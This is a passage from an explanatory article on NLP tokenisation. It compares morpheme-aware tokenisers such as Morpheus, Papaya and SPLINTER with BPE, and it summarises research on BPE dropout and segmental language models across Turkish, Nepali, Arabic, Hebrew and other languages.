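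On inflected Turkish words, Morpheus reached an F1 of 0.61 on MorphScore, compared with 0.44 for byte-level BPE. But Morpheus tokens are shorter, averaging 3.81 characters against 4.97 for BPE, so the same text takes 30 per cent more tokens. The same 58-million-parameter model also generated text 1.8 times as fast with BPE as with Morpheus.

Şakar trained one model with each tokeniser for 10,000 steps. The Morpheus model needed 1.451 bits to predict each character of new text, 2.8 per cent more than the BPE model's 1.411. Its loss per token was lower, at 3.83 nats against 4.86, because its tokens are shorter and therefore easier to predict.

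An earlier version of the paper ranked Morpheus first among the tokenisers that reproduce their input exactly. Şakar withdrew this claim after finding that the program had removed punctuation from Morpheus's text but still included it in the character count.

The new result is not conclusive either. The models ran for equal steps, and therefore on equal numbers of tokens, so the Morpheus model trained on 23 per cent less text. Şakar also trained each model only once. Another possible explanation for the result is that Morpheus sometimes cuts the same root differently in different words. In Nepali, morpheme boundaries improved prediction by about 1 per cent even with equal steps, so the two studies found opposite effects. Both used small models, and neither shows what would happen in a model of commercial size.

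### Stems that change shape

Even when a tokeniser cuts words correctly at morpheme boundaries, the same stem can end up as several different tokens. Turkish *köpek* ("dog") becomes *köpeğ-* before a vowel, as in *köpeğim* ("my dog"). Morpheus cuts this word correctly into *köpeğ* and *im*, but *köpeğ* and *köpek* are different strings, so they get different tokens. Words whose stems change are also hard to cut correctly. In Şakar's test of 13 words whose stem softens a consonant or drops a vowel, Morpheus and Morfessor each divided two correctly, and the ordinary subword tokenisers divided none correctly.

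A tokeniser can give all the variants of a morpheme the same number. TurkishTokenizer, a rule-based program in Şakar's comparison, does this for suffixes. It placed boundaries better than any other tokeniser tested, but it cannot restore the original text. It divides *saatlerde* ("at the hours") into *saat*, *lar* and *da*, and joining these gives *saatlarda*, which is not a word. It reproduced none of 5,000 lines of ordinary text exactly, partly because it also inserts spaces between the pieces. This may be acceptable in a model that only classifies text, but a chatbot has to spell words correctly.

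The writing system can cause a similar problem. Nepali *gareko* ("done") combines *gar-* and *-eko*, but in the script the *e* is a sign attached to the letter for *r*. Papaya never starts a token with such a sign, so it cannot split the word exactly at the morpheme boundary.

### Roots whose letters are not together

MorphBPE and Papaya both need a place to cut a word, but no cut separates root from pattern in an Arabic stem such as *kātib*. SPLINTER (Gazit et al., 2025) instead rearranges each word before ordinary tokenisation so that letters likely to belong together are adjacent. It removes letters one at a time and records each removed letter with its position.

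SPLINTER would ideally rewrite *maktūb* ("written"), spelled *m-k-t-ū-b*, by removing the *m* and the *ū*, which leaves *ktb*, followed by codes for the two removed letters. *Kātib* would become *ktb* followed by a code for the *ā*. Both words could then share a token for their root, and a program could use the codes to restore the spelling. SPLINTER selects the letters statistically, without a grammar, so it can remove the wrong ones. Gazit and colleagues examined its vocabularies in Hebrew, Arabic and Malay, but they trained models for practical tasks only in Hebrew. The rewritten words also contain extra symbols, which can make the text longer.

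### An analyser for each language

A tokeniser built around morpheme boundaries requires information about where those boundaries are, in addition to the text that BPE uses. Shrestha and Pradhan had a complete published grammar of Nepali, a resource many languages lack. They still had to extract 556 affixes from a document with corrupted lettering and check 233 rows of rules by hand. They then used word counts to compile a list of about 19,000 stems. A model for a hundred languages would need a separate set of rules and stems for each one.

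Rules also make mistakes that a larger list would not prevent. Nepali *khānā* means "food" but looks like the verb stem *khā-* ("eat") with an ending. Papaya gets this right because it gives priority to common nouns, but it wrongly splits *bharnā* ("admission") after the verb stem for "fill". Choosing correctly between two valid readings would require the rest of the sentence, and Papaya processes one word at a time.

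Morfessor does not need a grammar, and in Nepali it gave the same gain in prediction. BPE dropout needs no linguistic knowledge either. The tokeniser randomly skips some merges, so the model is trained on the same word split in different ways. In the French example, skipping the merge of *r* and *ons* would keep the suffix of *entrons* separate.

Visser, Grobler and Dunaiski (2026), in *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization*, tested whether BPE dropout, which randomly varies how words are split, helps because it sometimes cuts words at morpheme boundaries. They sampled 2,000 random splits of each word in four European languages. Average boundary F1 rose only modestly, and many of the best-aligned splits appeared fewer than 100 times. BPE dropout nevertheless improved BERT-style models when used in both pretraining and fine-tuning, especially when there was little training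 text. Using it only in fine-tuning sometimes gave worse results than not using it at all.

They then supplied aligned splits directly, replacing a quarter of the eligible words with their correct MorphyNet divisions during the later training. Models that had not seen random splits before gained an average of 0.4 per cent on recognising paraphrases and 0.6 per cent on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models that had seen them gained about 0.1 per cent on each. Part of the benefit of random splits may therefore come from the occasional splits that happen to fall on morpheme boundaries, but most of it seems to have another source.

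### Models that choose their own units

If people cannot supply morphemes for every language, a model might discover them by itself. A segmental language model learns how to divide words while it learns to predict text. Meyer (2026), in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, describes the main idea. An ordinary model calculates the probability of a text from one fixed sequence of tokens. A segmental model adds up the probabilities of all the ways of dividing it:

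*p*(*S*) = Σ<sub>*T* ∈ π(*S*)</sub> *p*(*T*)

where *S* is the text and π(*S*) is the set of possible divisions that respect the spaces between words. The word *dogs* alone allows eight, from *dogs* to *d*, *o*, *g*, *s*. Listing every division of a sentence is impossible, so the model works from left to right. If *α*<sub>*k*</sub> is the total probability of the first *k* characters, with *α*<sub>0</sub> = 1, then

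*α*<sub>*k*</sub> = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *α*<sub>*j*</sub> × *p*(characters *j* + 1 to *k* | characters 1 to *j*)

The sum covers every point *j* where the last piece could begin. It is practical to compute because pieces have a maximum length and the probability of a piece depends only on the preceding characters, however the model divided them. Training raises *p*(*S*), so the model comes to favour divisions that help it predict text.

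Meyer built two such models for the 2026 BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train good models on little text. One follows the design of GPT-2, and the other follows DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. Meyer trained them on 10 million or 100 million words of English. The table gives average scores on tests that needed no further training, such as choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair.

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
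|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with BPE | 46.5 | 50.6 |
| Segmental GPT | 47.2 | 50.8 |
| DeBERTa with fixed tokens | 46.6 | 49.4 |
| Segmental DeBERTa | 46.5 | 53.7 |

Only segmental DeBERTa trained on 100 million words showed a clear gain. The gain disappeared after further training on specific tasks, and ordinary DeBERTa then did slightly better. The segmental version took about five times as long to train as the ordinary one.

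The models learned to split words partly along morpheme boundaries, cutting *playing* into *play* and *ing*, and *sandbox* into *sand* and *box*. Their F1 against gold boundaries was well above the 11.6 per cent that random cuts would reach, but below Morfessor's 42.9 per cent. Segmental GPT also cut *jumping* into *jumpi* and *ng*. Because Meyer limited pieces to five letters, the models had to split even single-morpheme words like *kitchen*, which makes it harder to tell how they would split words without the limit.

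In *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?*, Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2026) looked for morphemes in 18 languages. They compared a segmental model with H-Net, which reads single bytes, predicts where each chunk of text should end, and does most of its processing on the chunks. H-Net's chunks can span several words.

The segmental model's boundary F1 ranged from about 0.26 in Telugu to 0.65 in Hindi. It generally did better than BPE and WordPiece, but in many languages Unigram or Morfessor matched morphemes better. H-Net scored below 0.1 in every language, and its chunks suit efficient processing but have little to do with morphemes. However, both models were tiny (about 2 million parameters for the segmental model and 3 million for H-Net), and a larger H-Net might divide text differently.

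During training, a segmental model's cuts can move toward morpheme boundaries or away from them. In English, the model first cut *reaping* into *rea* and *ping*, and later settled on *reap* and *ing*. In Tamil, it divided one verb form correctly after 450 steps, but by step 7,150 it was cutting through the stem. The training objective rewards only good prediction, and the model apparently predicted better with the wrong cut in the Tamil verb.

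Vemula and Krishnamurthy say that the model quickly found the roots and patterns of Hebrew, which works much like Arabic in this respect. But a segmental model also cuts words into consecutive pieces, so at best it can separate prefixes and suffixes from a stem, and it cannot collect the scattered letters of a root.

Giving a model every letter does not guarantee better results either. In the Telugu experiments, models with a vocabulary of single characters averaged 64.5 to 66.0, about the same as BPE. They may have been at a disadvantage, because inputs were limited to 128 tokens, which cover much less text when each token is one character. Altinok's character-level network was better than the word-level one at finding Turkish names, but it parsed sentences far less accurately than BERTurk, a Turkish BERT (57 against 75 per cent).

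Character-level models also do not seem to generalise as people do, as the test with invented Spanish verbs showed. Meyer's segmental models read characters and learn their own units, somewhat as children do. In the challenge's tests, their predictions matched human data less closely than those of ordinary models with fixed tokens, and none of the models did well.
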